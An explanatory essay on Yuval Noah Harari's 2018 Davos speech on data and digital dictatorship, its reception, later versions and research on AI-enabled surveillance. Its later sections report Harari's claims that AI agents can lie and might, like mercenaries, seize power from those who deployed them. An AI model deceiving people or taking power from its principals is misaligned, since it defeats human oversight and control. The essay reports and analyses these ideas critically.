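# Yuval Noah Harari's 2018 Davos speech on data, AI and digital dictatorship

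## What did Harari say at Davos in January 2018?

Yuval Noah Harari is a historian at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem and the author of the bestsellers *Sapiens*, on the human past, and *Homo Deus*, on the human future. On 24 January 2018 he spoke at the World Economic Forum's annual meeting of heads of government, executives and academics in Davos, Switzerland. He argued that whoever controls data will control the future of humanity and of life. He warned of the political danger of digital dictatorships, regimes that use data and algorithms to monitor, predict and steer their subjects. He also saw a biological danger that humanity would split into different species, because only a few people would own the means of redesigning bodies and minds.

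Harari was a celebrity by then. openDemocracy's *The unacknowledged fictions of Yuval Harari*, published after his next book came out, puts sales of his first two books at 12 million copies and lists Barack Obama, Bill Gates and Mark Zuckerberg among his fans. His husband, Itzik Yahav, who negotiates for him, turned down Davos in 2017 because the panels on offer were "not good enough", according to Ian Parker's *New Yorker* profile (reposted by the Canadian Friends of the Hebrew University). Yahav accepted a year later, when the Forum offered the main stage. The World Economic Forum (2018) lists Harari at 15:15, after an address by Angela Merkel, then German chancellor, at 14:20 and before the French president, Emmanuel Macron. Danaylov (2018), in *Yuval Harari at the World Economic Forum*, calls it his Davos debut. The only other listed speaker in his session was Gillian Tett, a *Financial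 Times* journalist who trained as an anthropologist.

The World Economic Forum's session page, *Will the Future Be Human?* (2018), has a recording of just under thirty minutes but no transcript. Reporters' quotations differ slightly in wording. The fullest set is in TechTalks' *AI, big data and the future of humanity*, and an independent set is in Lloyd Parry's AFP story *Data doom* (2018). The TechTalks article also discusses China's social credit scheme, surveillance by the US National Security Agency, software that guesses sexual orientation from a photograph, and CRISPR gene editing, but these examples are the writer's own and do not appear in the article's quotations from Harari.

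### The argument

Harari began by saying, "We are probably one of the last generations of homo sapiens." He said our successors will differ from us more than we differ from Neanderthals, and that people will create them by learning to engineer bodies, brains and minds, rather than through ordinary evolution. He had said most of this before. He opened a talk in February 2017 almost identically, as a transcript at The Singju Post shows, and the same month he told a New York audience that intelligent design might soon replace natural selection and produce the first inorganic life, according to the Carnegie Council's *Homo Deus* (2017). The transcribed talk focused on authority passing from human feelings to algorithms, while at Davos, speaking to politicians and executives, he focused on the people who own the data.

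Harari introduced the subject of ownership with a short history of wealth. Land was once the most important asset, and its concentration divided people into aristocrats and commoners. Then machinery became more important than land, and its concentration produced capitalists and proletarians. He said data is now replacing machinery. In his account, data makes its owners rich and also gives them access to what is happening inside other people.

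Harari used "hacking humans" to mean using data, computing power and biological knowledge to understand people better than they understand themselves, and so to manipulate them. The Sociable's *How to hack a human 101* (2018) reports that this requires a lot of computing power and biometric data, which are measurements of the body such as pulse, blood pressure, eye movements or brain activity. Harari credited two simultaneous revolutions with bringing these within reach. Computer science had produced machine learning, software that finds patterns in data instead of following hand-written rules, while biology and brain science were explaining what the body's measurements mean. The Spanish Inquisition and the KGB had neither the computing power nor the biological knowledge, so they could follow a person everywhere and still not know what that person felt.

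Harari called the idea that "organisms are algorithms" the big insight of the modern life sciences. He gave it one line at Davos, but in the 2017 talk he had explained it with a baboon that sees bananas on a tree and a lion nearby. To weigh the chance of starving against the chance of being caught, the baboon needs data on how many bananas there are and how ripe they are, how far away the lion is and whether it looks hungry, and how fast the baboon itself can run. Its senses take in the data, its nervous system does the calculation, and the baboon feels the result as courage if the odds favour the bananas or fear if they don't. If feelings are calculations of this kind, an outside machine with enough data could in principle run them too, or predict their results. Everything later in the speech depends on that step, which was already in dispute. The neuroscientist Antonio Damasio had questioned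 the slogan in HuffPost before Harari used it at Davos.

Harari used himself as his example of a hacked human. He came out as gay at 21, after years of denial. He suggested that an algorithm could have known sooner. As a teenager browses the internet or watches videos, sensors could record eye movements, blood pressure and brain activity, and software could compare the results with those of millions of other people. You might hide the truth from your classmates and from yourself, but you would "not be able to hide from Amazon, or Alibaba, or the secret police". A company could use the knowledge to sell things to a boy who had no idea why the advertisement appealed to him, and a police force could do worse. The example is vivid and rather favourable to the thesis, since it concerns a single trait in a person with strong reasons not to see it. Harari drew the general conclusion that algorithms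 could come to "predict my desires, manipulate my emotions and even take decisions on my behalf".

Harari then argued that democracy prevailed in the twentieth century in part because of how it handled information. Democracies spread information and decisions over many people and institutions, as markets do, while dictatorships concentrate both in one place. Harari calls these distributed and centralised data processing, and he said that one of the main reasons democracy prevailed was that the distributed kind worked better in the last century. AI and machine learning "might swing the pendulum" towards centralised systems. The likely reasoning is that human planners cannot process all the reports they collect, whereas a machine-learning system generally improves with more data, so concentrating data could change from a drawback into an advantage. On this view, democracy owes a good part of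 its success to the technology of the time and could lose that advantage as technology changes.

Harari described two routes to digital dictatorship in the speech without separating them. In the first, rulers read and manipulate their subjects individually. In the second, centralised states use information better than open ones, whether or not they can read anybody's mind. Either route could fail even if the other succeeded. The rulers are human in both. The Sociable's statement that people would come under the rule of the machines is its writer's interpretation, not Harari's.

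Harari's biological argument was that "once you can hack something, you can usually also engineer it". Natural selection and organic chemistry had governed life for four billion years. Now, he said, "Science is replacing evolution by natural selection with evolution by intelligent design." He joked that the designer was not a god above the clouds but our own clouds, run by computing companies. He added that life might also move beyond organic chemistry, and that if only a few people held the data, humanity would split into species instead of classes.

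That last inference depends on steps Harari did not spell out. Understanding an organism has to lead to redesigning it, an elite has to keep control of the redesign, and the differences have to last across generations. Biologists normally define a species as a population that does not interbreed with others, so being healthier or cleverer would not be enough to make a group a separate species. TechTalks notes that Harari did not elaborate on these comments, and itself brings up CRISPR. The debate since then has mostly been about heritable genome editing and polygenic embryo screening. Heritable genome editing changes the DNA of an embryo, egg or sperm so that the change passes to later generations. Polygenic embryo screening selects among IVF embryos using scores that add up the small effects of many genes.

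Harari said he did not know who should own the data. Merkel had raised the same question in her own Davos speech, where she worried that the world would overtake Europe while Europeans were still asking it. Harari said societies have long experience of regulating land and machines, but data is "everywhere and nowhere at the same time", and anyone can copy it at almost no cost. He thought the familiar privacy complaints about companies tracking what we buy and where we go overlooked a bigger issue, data about our bodies. He was also wary of nationalising the data, since that might only replace corporate power with a digital dictatorship. He did not think governments were ready to be "entrusted with the future of life and the universe" when so many politicians could offer no meaningful vision of the future. He asked lawyers, scientists, philosophers and even poets to work on the question. TechTalks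 reasonably complained that he did not discuss giving the data back to the people it describes.

### The North Korean bracelet

Harari's best-known illustration of digital dictatorship is a hypothetical bracelet that the North Korean state forces its citizens to wear so that it can tell what they feel about their leader. Social scientists use the term "preference falsification" for hiding one's real opinions in public, usually from fear. The bracelet would defeat this because a pulse is harder to fake than applause.

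Harari used the example of a North Korean bracelet at Davos in 2018, but the familiar version, which asks listeners to imagine North Korea in twenty years, comes from his second big Davos speech, on 23 January 2020 (World Economic Forum, *Read Yuval Harari's blistering warning to Davos in full*, 2020). The physicist Marcelo Gleiser, writing five weeks after the 2018 session, attributes the example to that session (*Biometric Data and the Rise of Digital Dictatorship*, 2018). A rough digest on the blogging site Steemit, *The new goal of technological elites is our brain*, also describes a compulsory wristband that reports how its wearer reacts to a poster of the leader. The digest places the remark near the end, after a comment on Israeli surveillance in the West Bank, so Harari probably made it in the conversation that followed the prepared talk.

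Both accounts include the milder point that people in free countries may willingly hand over the same data for better medical care. Gleiser also mentions customers who trade it for services.

### What he forecast, and how firmly

Several of Harari's predictions depend on conditions that he defined loosely. He did not say what it would take for democracy to "adapt", so if democracies survive, one can always say that they adapted. Nor did he say how few hands are "too few". He qualified most of what he said about dictatorship and elites with "might", "may" or "if". But he stated the underlying premise as a present fact, telling the hall, according to Lloyd Parry, that "we can hack human beings and other organisms".

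The dates are even vaguer. The Sociable and getAbstract's *Will the Future Be Human?* both report that Harari expected humanity to be replaced within one or two centuries. In the 2017 talk he had said "in a century or two at most, I guess". Gleiser, who approves of the vagueness, reports that when somebody asked for a date, the answer was decades, possibly a century. These figures need not conflict, since biometric surveillance could arrive long before a new species does, but Harari never dated the political forecasts more precisely than to the century. The forecasts are listed separately below, with the wording from TechTalks.

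1. Humans like us will disappear: "We are probably one of the last generations of homo sapiens." There is a "probably" and no condition. The horizon is a century or two.
2. Engineered bodies, brains and minds will be "the main product of the economy of the 21st century". Harari attached no hedge and no condition, and the wording sets a limit of 2100.
3. Algorithms will monitor eye movements, blood pressure and brain activity, "and they will know" what people hide even from themselves. This has no hedge, and no date.
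4. AI "might make centralized data processing far more efficient than distributed data processing". The hedge is "might", and the period is the 21st century.
5. People "will come to live under the rule of digital dictatorships". The condition is that democracy "cannot adapt to these new conditions"; elsewhere in the speech it is "if we are not careful". He gave no date.
6. Humanity will split into species. The condition is that "too much of the data becomes concentrated in too few hands", again with no date of its own.
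7. An elite "might gain the power to re-engineer the future of life itself". A later version says that a tiny elite "may" come to control the shape of future life forms if nobody regulates the ownership of data. It has no date.
8. Life will move beyond organic chemistry. TechTalks paraphrases this one with a "might", and Harari attached neither a condition nor a date to it.

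## How did the speech spread, and how has Harari changed its warning?

The speech was on the news wires within two days. In an AFP story of 26 January 2018, Lloyd Parry arranged remarks from that week's Davos into five stages by which digital technology would subjugate humanity: robots take the jobs, apps addict people, algorithms control minds, dictators seize the data, and people lose their humanity. Harari provided most of the material on mind control and dehumanisation. For the stage on dictators, Lloyd Parry paired Merkel's remark on data ownership with a warning from the billionaire investor George Soros, who said in a dinner speech that Facebook and Google might compromise themselves by cooperating with the Russian and Chinese authorities, and so create a "web of totalitarian control". Soros feared deals between particular companies and governments, whereas Harari's argument applies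 to anyone who ends up with the data.

Soros may well have caused a bigger stir than Harari that week. In *The Anxious Euphoria of Davos*, Naím (2018) names artificial intelligence as one of the meeting's dominant themes. He quotes Google's Sundar Pichai in its favour, Alibaba's Jack Ma on its dangers and Soros at length, but never mentions Harari. Although this is one columnist's selection, it is some evidence against the later idea that everyone at Davos was talking about Harari.

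The video spread more slowly. The World Economic Forum streamed the session live, Danaylov recommended the recording to his blog's readers on 1 February, and Gleiser devoted his column on NPR's science blog to it on 28 February. He called the talk "riveting" and compared it to the futurist Ray Kurzweil's "singularity", though without Kurzweil's hope that technology will make people immortal. No dated view count for the video can be established, so its reach is better judged by how often Harari and others reused it.

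### The same argument, three months later

In April 2018 Harari took the argument to the TED conference, appearing as a hologram transmitted from Tel Aviv. The Yalta European Strategy conference's biography of him calls it the first TED talk by a digital avatar. Much of *Why fascism is so tempting* (2018) distinguishes nationalism, the belief that one's nation is unique, from fascism, the belief that it is supreme and that one owes nothing to anyone else. The Davos material comes about halfway through. Harari had said at Davos that concentrated ownership produced social classes, but in the TED talk he uses it to define dictatorship, in which a government or a small elite holds too much of the land, later too many of the machines, and now too much of the data.

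Harari also explained the step about centralised data processing that he had passed over at Davos. If machine learning could handle all the information in one place, the main handicap of authoritarian regimes would become "their greatest advantage". He sounded a little firmer than in January, when he said only that AI "might" favour the centralised system. He now said the greatest danger to liberal democracy was that information technology "will make dictatorships more efficient than democracies", though he was describing a danger, not quite making a forecast.

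At TED, Harari said engineers should prevent too much data from being concentrated in too few hands and find ways to make distributed processing at least as efficient as centralised processing. He said everyone else should get to know their own weaknesses before somebody exploits them. Chris Anderson, who runs TED, objected that a company is easier to bring down than a government, since dissatisfied customers can leave. Harari replied that a corporation that really controls the data "is our real government", and that people whose desires it had shaped would mistake those desires for their own. His reply depends on such manipulation being effective, and he offered no evidence that it is.

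Harari's book *21 Lessons for the 21st Century* came out in September. That autumn, The Atlantic ran his essay "Why Technology Favors Tyranny", which makes the case about centralised data at greater length. *Will Smart Robots Fight Our Wars and Take Our Jobs?* (Worrall, 2018) instead introduced the book to National Geographic's readers mainly through robots. Harari still used his Davos phrasing in a late December interview with Nautilus, *Yuval Noah Harari Is Worried About Our Souls*, where he said that AI and bioengineering "make it possible to hack human beings and other organisms".

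### Why technology executives welcomed him

Harari's book tour took him to California, where the people he was warning about hosted him for dinner. Nellie Bowles followed him for a few days for the New York Times (2018). Reed Hastings, the head of Netflix, threw him a party, the leaders of Alphabet's secretive research division X invited him in, and Bill Gates praised the book in print. Battelle Media's *When Tech Loves Its Fiercest Critics, Buyer Beware* (2018) called him "tech's favorite self-flagellant", eighteen months after the same writer had complained that nobody in the industry was discussing *Homo Deus*. The enthusiasm lasted at least until 2020, when Jeff Bezos testified to Congress by video and two of the six books visible on a shelf behind him were Harari's, according to The Atlantic's *A Brief History of Yuval Noah Harari* (2024).

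Tristan Harris, a former design ethicist at Google, found this baffling because Harari's argument undermines any business that depends on advertising and attention. Harari was also puzzled, and asked Bowles, "Maybe I'm missing something?"

Bowles suspected that Silicon Valley already had little faith in democracy, so Harari's predictions of its decline did not sound like an accusation. She pointed to coders' long-standing wariness of regulation and Mark Zuckerberg's admiration for the emperor Augustus. Harari thought some of his admirers were frightened of what they were building. Hastings gave a more personal reason, noting that Harari carries no phone and spends long periods meditating off the grid: "We see in him who we wish we were."

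In a less charitable *New Yorker* profile, Parker wrote that executives would rather "cast a furrowed gaze toward the distant future" than rewrite their privacy policies or algorithms. Harari made it easy for them to avoid those changes. Asked how politicians should respond to the technology, he told Parker, "I don't know what the answer is." He also saw some of the harm done by a company like Facebook as bugs that good engineers were trying to fix.

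Parker's explanation seems the strongest, and the reception of Soros at Davos supports it. Soros called Facebook and Google near-monopolies and wanted governments to regulate them as public utilities. An executive at one of the largest technology companies told Naím that Soros was exaggerating and that the industry would solve the problems itself. Harari also wanted rules, but he couldn't say which, so no company had to work out what they would cost. He did criticise the industry, though. He had told the TED audience that Silicon Valley pioneered the hacking of feelings that democracy's enemies now practise. After his visit to X, his party reported that younger employees worried about making society less free, while executives generally thought their impact was positive. He also saw the danger in his own position, telling Bowles that if the elites coddle you, it must mean that you don't want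 to frighten them, and "You can become the intellectual entertainment."

### A warning recut as a plan

Others took the speech as a confession. In a YouTube video, the comedian and conspiracy theorist JP Sears asked whether Klaus Schwab, the World Economic Forum's founder, was the most dangerous man in the world. He presented Harari as a "reptile" with a plan to dominate the population through "organism hacking". Most of the clips he used came from the 2018 speech.

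*False* (2022), by Logically Facts, compares the clips with the full speech, in which Harari was warning against that kind of control. The editing relied largely on the word "we", which Harari used to mean human beings in general and Sears framed as meaning the Forum. The speech was unusually easy to abuse in this way because Harari tends to present the premise he fears as an accomplishment. "We can hack human beings" sounds like a boast if the clip ends there. Harari also did not speak for the Forum, and AAP FactCheck's *Bonkers Bible claim twists author's words*, which deals with a separate rumour, reports a spokesman's statement that Harari was neither an adviser nor an employee.

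### From data owners to AI agents

In January 2018, Harari warned about the power of people who own data. When he returned to Davos in 2020, in a speech the World Economic Forum published in full, he extended the warning from classes to countries. He said that Britain, Japan and a few others industrialised first in the nineteenth century and went on to conquer most of the world. AI could repeat the pattern, making a few high-tech hubs immensely wealthy while other countries go bankrupt or become "data-colonies". He asked his listeners to imagine that somebody in San Francisco or Beijing knows the medical and personal history of every politician, judge and journalist in their country. The country would keep its flag and its elections, but "you don't need to send soldiers" to control a country when you know that much about the people who run it and report on it.

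He listed digital dictatorship as the other major political danger. He warned his audience that the rich and powerful could expect to be watched more closely than anyone else, as the communist elite was under Stalin. In April, he used the pandemic as a more immediate example, telling India Today that surveillance was moving "under the skin", to body temperature and blood pressure. According to the transcript in Lead Stories' *Video Clips Do Not Show Yuval Noah Harari Celebrating Mass Surveillance* (2022), he said this was necessary against the epidemic but could produce new totalitarian regimes if it continued afterward.

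In these warnings, humans hold the power. Harari told Davos in 2020 that he was not describing "a science fiction scenario of robots rebelling against humans", and that far more primitive AI would be enough to upset the global balance. He came closer to his later view in one passage, where he predicted that algorithms would decide who gets a loan and whether a central bank raises interest rates, and that within a couple of decades no human would understand the financial system. Even there, the algorithm has no aims of its own, though people obey it without understanding its reasoning.

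Harari's warning changed after ChatGPT arrived. By September 2023, Fortune (2023) reported, he was describing AI as an alien intelligence "coming from California" that would take the power to control the world from humans.

The World Economic Forum's *An Honest Conversation on AI and Humanity* (2026), a session that Digital Watch (2026) dates to 22 January, contains a more developed version of the warning. Harari said that a knife is a tool because the person holding it decides whether to cut salad or commit murder, whereas AI is an agent, "a knife that can decide by itself". He added that AI can invent new kinds of knives and can lie. He asked the leaders present whether their countries would recognise AIs as legal persons. He warned that they had little time to decide, because bots had already operated as persons on social media for a decade, and in another ten years somebody else would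 have settled the matter for the courts, the markets and the churches.

His two main images for these agents don't fit together well. In one, AIs are immigrants that arrive at the speed of light, take jobs, change the culture and remain loyal to a corporation or government across the ocean, most probably in China or the United States. In the other, they are like the Anglo-Saxon mercenaries of the traditional story, hired by a king of the Britons to fight the Picts and the Scots. The mercenaries won, noticed that their employers were rich, weak and disunited, and took the country. Loyal AIs would leave power with whoever sent them, as in the data colony of 2020 but with better software, whereas rebellious ones would take power from everybody, including the sender. Harari seems to believe in both dangers, but a government worried about the first would want AI of its own, while the second is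 a reason to hesitate before building any.

Harari also changed the role of feelings in his argument. In 2018 he presented them as a weakness that a machine could exploit. In 2026 he focused more on words, saying that AI would take over "anything made of words", including law, books and scripture-based religion, and that humans might keep a place through non-verbal feelings, which no evidence suggests AIs have. The two positions are compatible, because a machine can detect fear without feeling it. The moderator, the neuroscientist Irene Tracey, suggested that people might still value human thought, just as they value Olympic runners even though machines can go faster. Harari responded with a choice between a sympathetic human financial adviser and an AI that has no life story but gives better advice.

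He kept using the distinction between agent and tool for the rest of the year. In a July interview for El País, *Yuval Noah Harari* (Jiménez Barca, 2026), he applied it to an armed drone that chooses which building to hit and might invent a new weapon. On 5 October he appeared before 900 people in a London chapel with Maria Ressa, the Filipino journalist and Nobel laureate. The Nerve's *Yuval Noah Harari on the threat of AI* (2026) took its headline from his remark that fascism isn't the worst case, because "Fascism is still human". In his 2018 TED talk, the danger he warned of was fascism equipped with data. He probably means that people can outlive or overthrow human rulers, while a superior non-human intelligence might never give power back. He argued that no less intelligent entity has ever controlled a more intelligent one, in history or in evolution. That claim is too strong, since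 parasites can control more intelligent hosts, but his own example of chickens does support his point.

In all these versions, Harari has insisted that people can still choose. In 2018 he said digital dictatorship would come only "if we are not careful", and in 2020 he said "Technology is never deterministic". Carole Cadwalladr, who hosted the London event, gave its core message as "nothing is inevitable". He sounded more certain about the future of the species in September 2019, when, as Parker reports, he told Israel's president that he could "pretty much assure" him there would be no *Homo sapiens* in two hundred years.

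He has also called for rules every time, and the rules have become easier to state. In 2018 he wanted somebody to regulate the ownership of data but did not know how. In 2020 he wanted global rules for AI and bioengineering, like those of the football World Cup, where rivals compete fiercely under rules they all accept. In London he said he did not want to stop AI, which could do a lot of good in medicine and transport. But he said nobody should race to build superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. Here, unlike in his earlier appeals, he was asking particular companies to give something up.

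## Has control of data and AI strengthened dictatorships?

In his Atlantic essay *Why Technology Favors Tyranny* (2018), Harari uses the Soviet Union to illustrate his argument about centralised data. Nobody there could process all the information fast enough, which he gives as one reason it made far worse decisions than the United States and its economy fell behind. He argues that with machine learning, a government that holds everything about a billion people in one database will get much better algorithms than one that respects privacy and holds partial information on a million. He concludes that centralising information, the old handicap of dictatorships, "may become their decisive advantage".

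In Harari's example, a state that ordered all its citizens to have their DNA sequenced and to share their health records would gain an immense lead in genetics over countries that keep such records private. This is plausible, but a DNA sequence isn't affected by anyone's wish to please the government. Citizens and officials have reason to flatter the government in what they report, and he says little in the essay about whether those reports are true.

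### Bad information at the centre

*Spirals of Delusion*, a 2022 Foreign Affairs essay by the political scientists Farrell, Newman and Wallace, criticizes that gap. Its target is the Atlantic essay, but that essay repeats the argument of the Davos speech, so the objection applies to both. In *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be*, Farrell (2023) admits he wrote out of vexation that "someone on the Internet was wrong", and complains that Harari's piece had been warping the debate since 2018.

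They argue that any government has to find out whether its policies worked. In a democracy, voters, journalists and opposition parties tell the government, even when it doesn't want to hear. A dictator silences them because they are dangerous to him, and then depends on subordinates who have reasons to distort the truth. Chinese officials could win promotion through rapid growth, so they often manipulated the growth figures. China built an online system for reporting diseases after the SARS outbreak of 2003. But when a similar illness appeared in Wuhan in 2019, the local authorities punished the doctor who reported it and kept telling Beijing that there were no new cases, a problem that more computing power in Beijing would not have solved.

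Machine learning can make such errors worse. If the police train a system to find dissidents using past arrest records, those records reflect whom they already suspected. The software therefore directs officers back to the same groups, and the new arrests seem to confirm its predictions. Democracies have this problem too, but there the people affected can protest with some chance of success. Under a dictatorship, the software has the same biases as the officials, and it is dangerous for anyone who notices the mistake to point it out.

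China's leaders hope that a national network of cameras and drones will show them what is happening in the provinces without local officials, who want promotion, filtering it first. This would probably make some lies harder to tell, but officials also run the machines. During the pandemic, a colour-coded app decided whether people in China could travel or enter public places. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (Anastasopoulos and Lian, 2026) recounts how, in 2022, local officials in Henan province reportedly turned the codes red for depositors who were trying to reach their failing rural banks to protest. Anyone in Beijing who relied on the health data would have seen a disease outbreak instead of a bank run.

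Farrell concedes that the Foreign Affairs essay made "plausibility claims", which nobody should stake their life on. The political scientist Eddie Yang has since tested part of the argument in *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*, which describes an "authoritarian data problem": people under repression watch what they say, so their words contain less useful information for training AI. Purdue University, where Yang works, says the paper is forthcoming in the American Journal of Political Science.

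By Farrell's account, Yang took 10 million posts from Weibo, a Chinese service similar to Twitter, and scored them with a political sensitivity model that a Chinese social media company uses. The AI was less accurate at censorship when there had been more censorship and repression beforehand. According to an earlier abstract, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023), accuracy fell further in times of crisis, when people start to say what they think. The software had learned from cautious posts and was then used on angry ones, when the censors most needed it.

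Yang found that adding more posts from the censored platform brought negligible improvement, although more data is the obvious remedy and Harari's argument relies on it. Adding posts by Chinese-language users of Twitter, which Chinese censors do not control, improved accuracy significantly. These posts let the model learn from the sort of language that people on Weibo had trained themselves to avoid.

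This is strong evidence against the claim that a dictatorship gains simply by collecting more data. It is weaker evidence that dictatorships will fail, because the experiment also shows how they could get around the problem. Yang and Roberts (2023), in *The Authoritarian Data Problem*, warn that data from democracies is valuable to repressive AI, and a censor can copy much of it from the public internet. Large language models may make this easier, since their developers train them on text from all over the world. Yang's study also measures how well software censors posts, not how well a government rules or how long it lasts.

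Older research suggests that a regime can learn a lot from social media if it lets people talk. *Why Does China Allow Freer Social Media?* examined 13.2 billion Weibo posts from 2009 to 2013 and found millions that discussed protests. The researchers could use these posts to predict most protests a day ahead, and corruption charges against particular people a year ahead. The predictions worked because censors had left so many posts online, so they seem to give Harari only qualified support.

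Closer surveillance tends to make the information it gathers less reliable. Karpa, in *Surveillance Silences the Informed*, reports a survey experiment with 5,025 people in Kazakhstan in November 2023, which supports the view that surveillance signals a state's power to repress and so discourages political speech. As the title indicates, the informed fall silent, and a ruler would presumably learn most from them. But silence can also help a dictator. Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Is there really a dictator's dilemma?*, point out that heavy repression leaves the opposition, as well as the ruler, unsure how popular the ruler is, and people who don't know that their neighbours are angry may never dare to protest.

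### Facial recognition and protest

The best evidence on Harari's side comes from *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023), which matched 9,267 reports of political unrest in China between 2014 and 2020 with government purchases of facial recognition. It identified 28,023 contracts between public security agencies and facial-recognition companies among almost three million public contracts. One of them, with a police department in Heilongjiang province, required a system covering at least 30 million people.

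They first asked whether unrest led local police to buy more facial recognition. In the quarter after an increase in unrest of one standard deviation (a measure of how much a quantity usually varies), purchases rose by about 0.20 standard deviations. A third factor, such as a local economic boom, might have caused both, so the researchers also isolated the unrest they could predict from local weather on days when there was unrest elsewhere in China. A thunderstorm can affect unrest but gives the police no other obvious reason to buy facial recognition. The estimate then rose to between 0.35 and 0.38. It depends somewhat on how the method randomly divides the data, and the median across a hundred such divisions was 0.24. The smaller estimates are safer to rely on, but all of them show purchases rising after unrest.

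The researchers then tested whether the purchases reduced unrest. Simply comparing places would mislead, because the police buy the most AI where they expect trouble. The researchers instead looked at weather that usually encourages unrest, and found that it led to less unrest in places where the police had already accumulated more AI. AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, had no such effect. Police forces that bought more AI later hired fewer officers and shifted towards skilled desk jobs.

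The companies benefited as well. Within two years of a first contract that followed unrest, a company was producing about ten more software products, an increase of 48.6%, and many were for commercial customers. It also became three times as likely to start exporting. Harari had argued that AI might remove dictatorships' old disadvantage in innovation, and in this one industry repression seems to have funded innovation. Beraja and colleagues do not think China owes its stability primarily to AI, or its AI industry primarily to repression.

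The study supports a narrower claim than Harari's forecast. His Davos speech described two routes to digital dictatorship, mind-reading and efficient central planning, but the police in this study needed only a list of names. Facial recognition shows police who was in the square, but it doesn't show what those people felt or help a ministry plan an economy. According to *How Authoritarianism Transforms*, a review of research on digital dictatorship, Xu Xu similarly found in 2020 that more digital surveillance leads to more targeted repression, so a ruler can spend less on buying people's support.

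Anastasopoulos and Lian similarly argue that AI helps a state confirm the identity of somebody it already suspects but is bad at finding unknown opponents in a whole population. If one citizen in ten thousand is a threat and the software is 99% accurate, then in a population of a million it would flag 99 of the 100 real opponents, along with about 10,000 innocent people. Making the software less sensitive would cause the police to miss more real opponents, while making it more sensitive would lead them to harass even more people who had caused no trouble until then. Better software would reduce the errors, but Anastasopoulos and Lian expect people to keep changing their behaviour to avoid it.

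The arithmetic is right, but some governments worry about it less than others. The same software narrows the search from a million people to about ten thousand, and a large police force can handle that many if it doesn't care whom it harms.

### Xinjiang, Iran and the West Bank

The Chinese government did not seem to mind that its surveillance in Xinjiang was inaccurate. In 2019 Human Rights Watch reverse-engineered a phone app that police there used to collect information on the region's mostly Muslim population and report people to a central database. The app prompted officers to investigate lawful behaviour, such as not socialising with neighbours or often avoiding the front door. This is a hopeless way to find terrorists, but it didn't need to be accurate to frighten a minority, because the state was prepared to detain people on very slight grounds.

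Elsewhere in China, automation has mostly made censorship faster. WeChat, Weibo and Douyin adopted AI tools once there were too many posts for human reviewers to check (Carnegie Endowment, 2026). A leading Chinese company also sells a censorship system it developed, which Cao, Li and Yue (2025) analyse in *AI-tocracy*, a different paper from the facial recognition study of the same title. Automated censorship did not prevent the "white paper" protests of November 2022, when crowds in several cities held up blank sheets against the pandemic restrictions. PRIO's *AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence* notes that the movement had grown over months despite heavy online censorship. The government dropped most of the restrictions in December, and detained or pressured some of the protesters.

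After the protests that began in 2022, Iran installed AI-driven street cameras to catch women who broke the compulsory dress code. Anastasopoulos and Lian report that many women kept defying it. In January 2026, millions of people across all 31 provinces joined the largest protests since 1979. The cameras did not prevent or end the uprising, and the regime survived by using live ammunition and foreign militias. More than thirty thousand people may have died. This should count heavily against the idea that surveillance has made violence unnecessary, although Iran's cameras were far cruder than Harari's imaginary bracelet.

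The same events can also be read more darkly, because the Iranian government still needed thousands of men who were willing to shoot. Truex's *Will AI Create Permanent Dictatorships?* quotes the argument that today's autocracies are limited by their need for people to carry out orders, since people are only willing to be so inhumane, and that AI could remove this limit. No regime has yet tested the idea, and it concerns machines that follow orders more than data.

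Harari's main example of surveillance in the Atlantic essay comes from Israel, which holds competitive elections. He wrote that Israel had built "a working prototype for a total-surveillance regime" in the occupied West Bank, where microphones, cameras, drones and spy software let surprisingly few soldiers control about 2.5 million Palestinians. In October 2017, a Palestinian labourer posted a photograph of himself beside a bulldozer with the words "Good morning". Facebook's software translated the greeting as "Hurt them", and Israeli forces arrested him, then released him when they realised the mistake. Surveillance of this kind has grown since. In September 2025, Microsoft cut off some cloud and AI services to an Israeli military unit after The Guardian reported that the unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on the company's servers.

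Farrell and colleagues' distinction between democracies and dictatorships does not fully fit this case. Israelis can vote out the government that runs the system, but the Palestinians subject to it cannot, so the people who suffer from its errors have little power to correct them. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026), a preprint by Jeba Sania, Marta Ziosi and Fazl Barez, also looks beyond that distinction. According to Tech Policy Press' *Researchers Detail How AI Systems Can Enable Authoritarianism*, it looks for authoritarian practices under any form of government and argues that AI extends their reach, makes them cheaper and obscures who is accountable.

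### Harari's concession

In the Atlantic essay, Harari wrote that we should fear AI "because it will probably always obey its human masters, and never rebel". He changed his mind in *Nexus* (2024), his history of information networks, where he argues that dictators also have reasons to fear it. A chatbot trained on a constitution that guarantees free speech may detect that the country has none, and the secret police can't frighten it. A ruler who relies on an algorithm to detect plots can also come under its control, because a paranoid man with no independent advisers can't check its reports.

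Harari still thinks AI makes it easier to concentrate information. But he has accepted a good part of his critics' case, because the lack of a check on the algorithm is the same lack of feedback that Farrell and colleagues described. If his current view is right, centralisation gives a dictator more power over his subjects but also makes him more vulnerable to his own tools. That vulnerability is still almost entirely hypothetical, whereas the Chinese police have been buying facial recognition for more than a decade.

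### Is AI behind the decline of democracy?

Democracy has lost ground since 2018. The V-Dem Institute in Gothenburg, which rates political systems using the judgements of several thousand experts, counted 91 autocracies and 88 democracies in 2024, the first time in more than twenty years that autocracies were in the majority. According to the American organisation Freedom House, 2024 was also the nineteenth consecutive year of decline in political rights and civil liberties. In a separate report on the internet in November 2025, Freedom House found that online freedom had fallen for the fifteenth year running, with conditions worse in 28 of 72 countries and better in 17.

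These figures fit Harari's warning, but they can't show that AI was responsible. The decline Freedom House recorded began in 2006, years before police forces could buy reliable facial recognition. Governments that dismantle democracy still mostly do it by taking over courts, harassing journalists and tilting elections, methods that predate computers. The indices would also look much the same whether AI had made a government more repressive or an already repressive government had bought it.

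To tell these apart, researchers have to compare similar places with more and less of the technology, as Beraja and colleagues did. Their study is good evidence that AI helps a dictatorship keep order, but the country they studied was already a dictatorship, so the results can't establish whether AI turns democracies into dictatorships. No study described here shows that it has.

### Data or computing power?

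Harari's political forecast depends on an economic one, that data is replacing machinery as the most important asset. The idea was common at the time. Farrell and colleagues recall that the computer scientist Kai-Fu Lee called data the new oil and China the new OPEC. On that view, a country with over a billion people and weak protections against state surveillance should have been very hard to beat.

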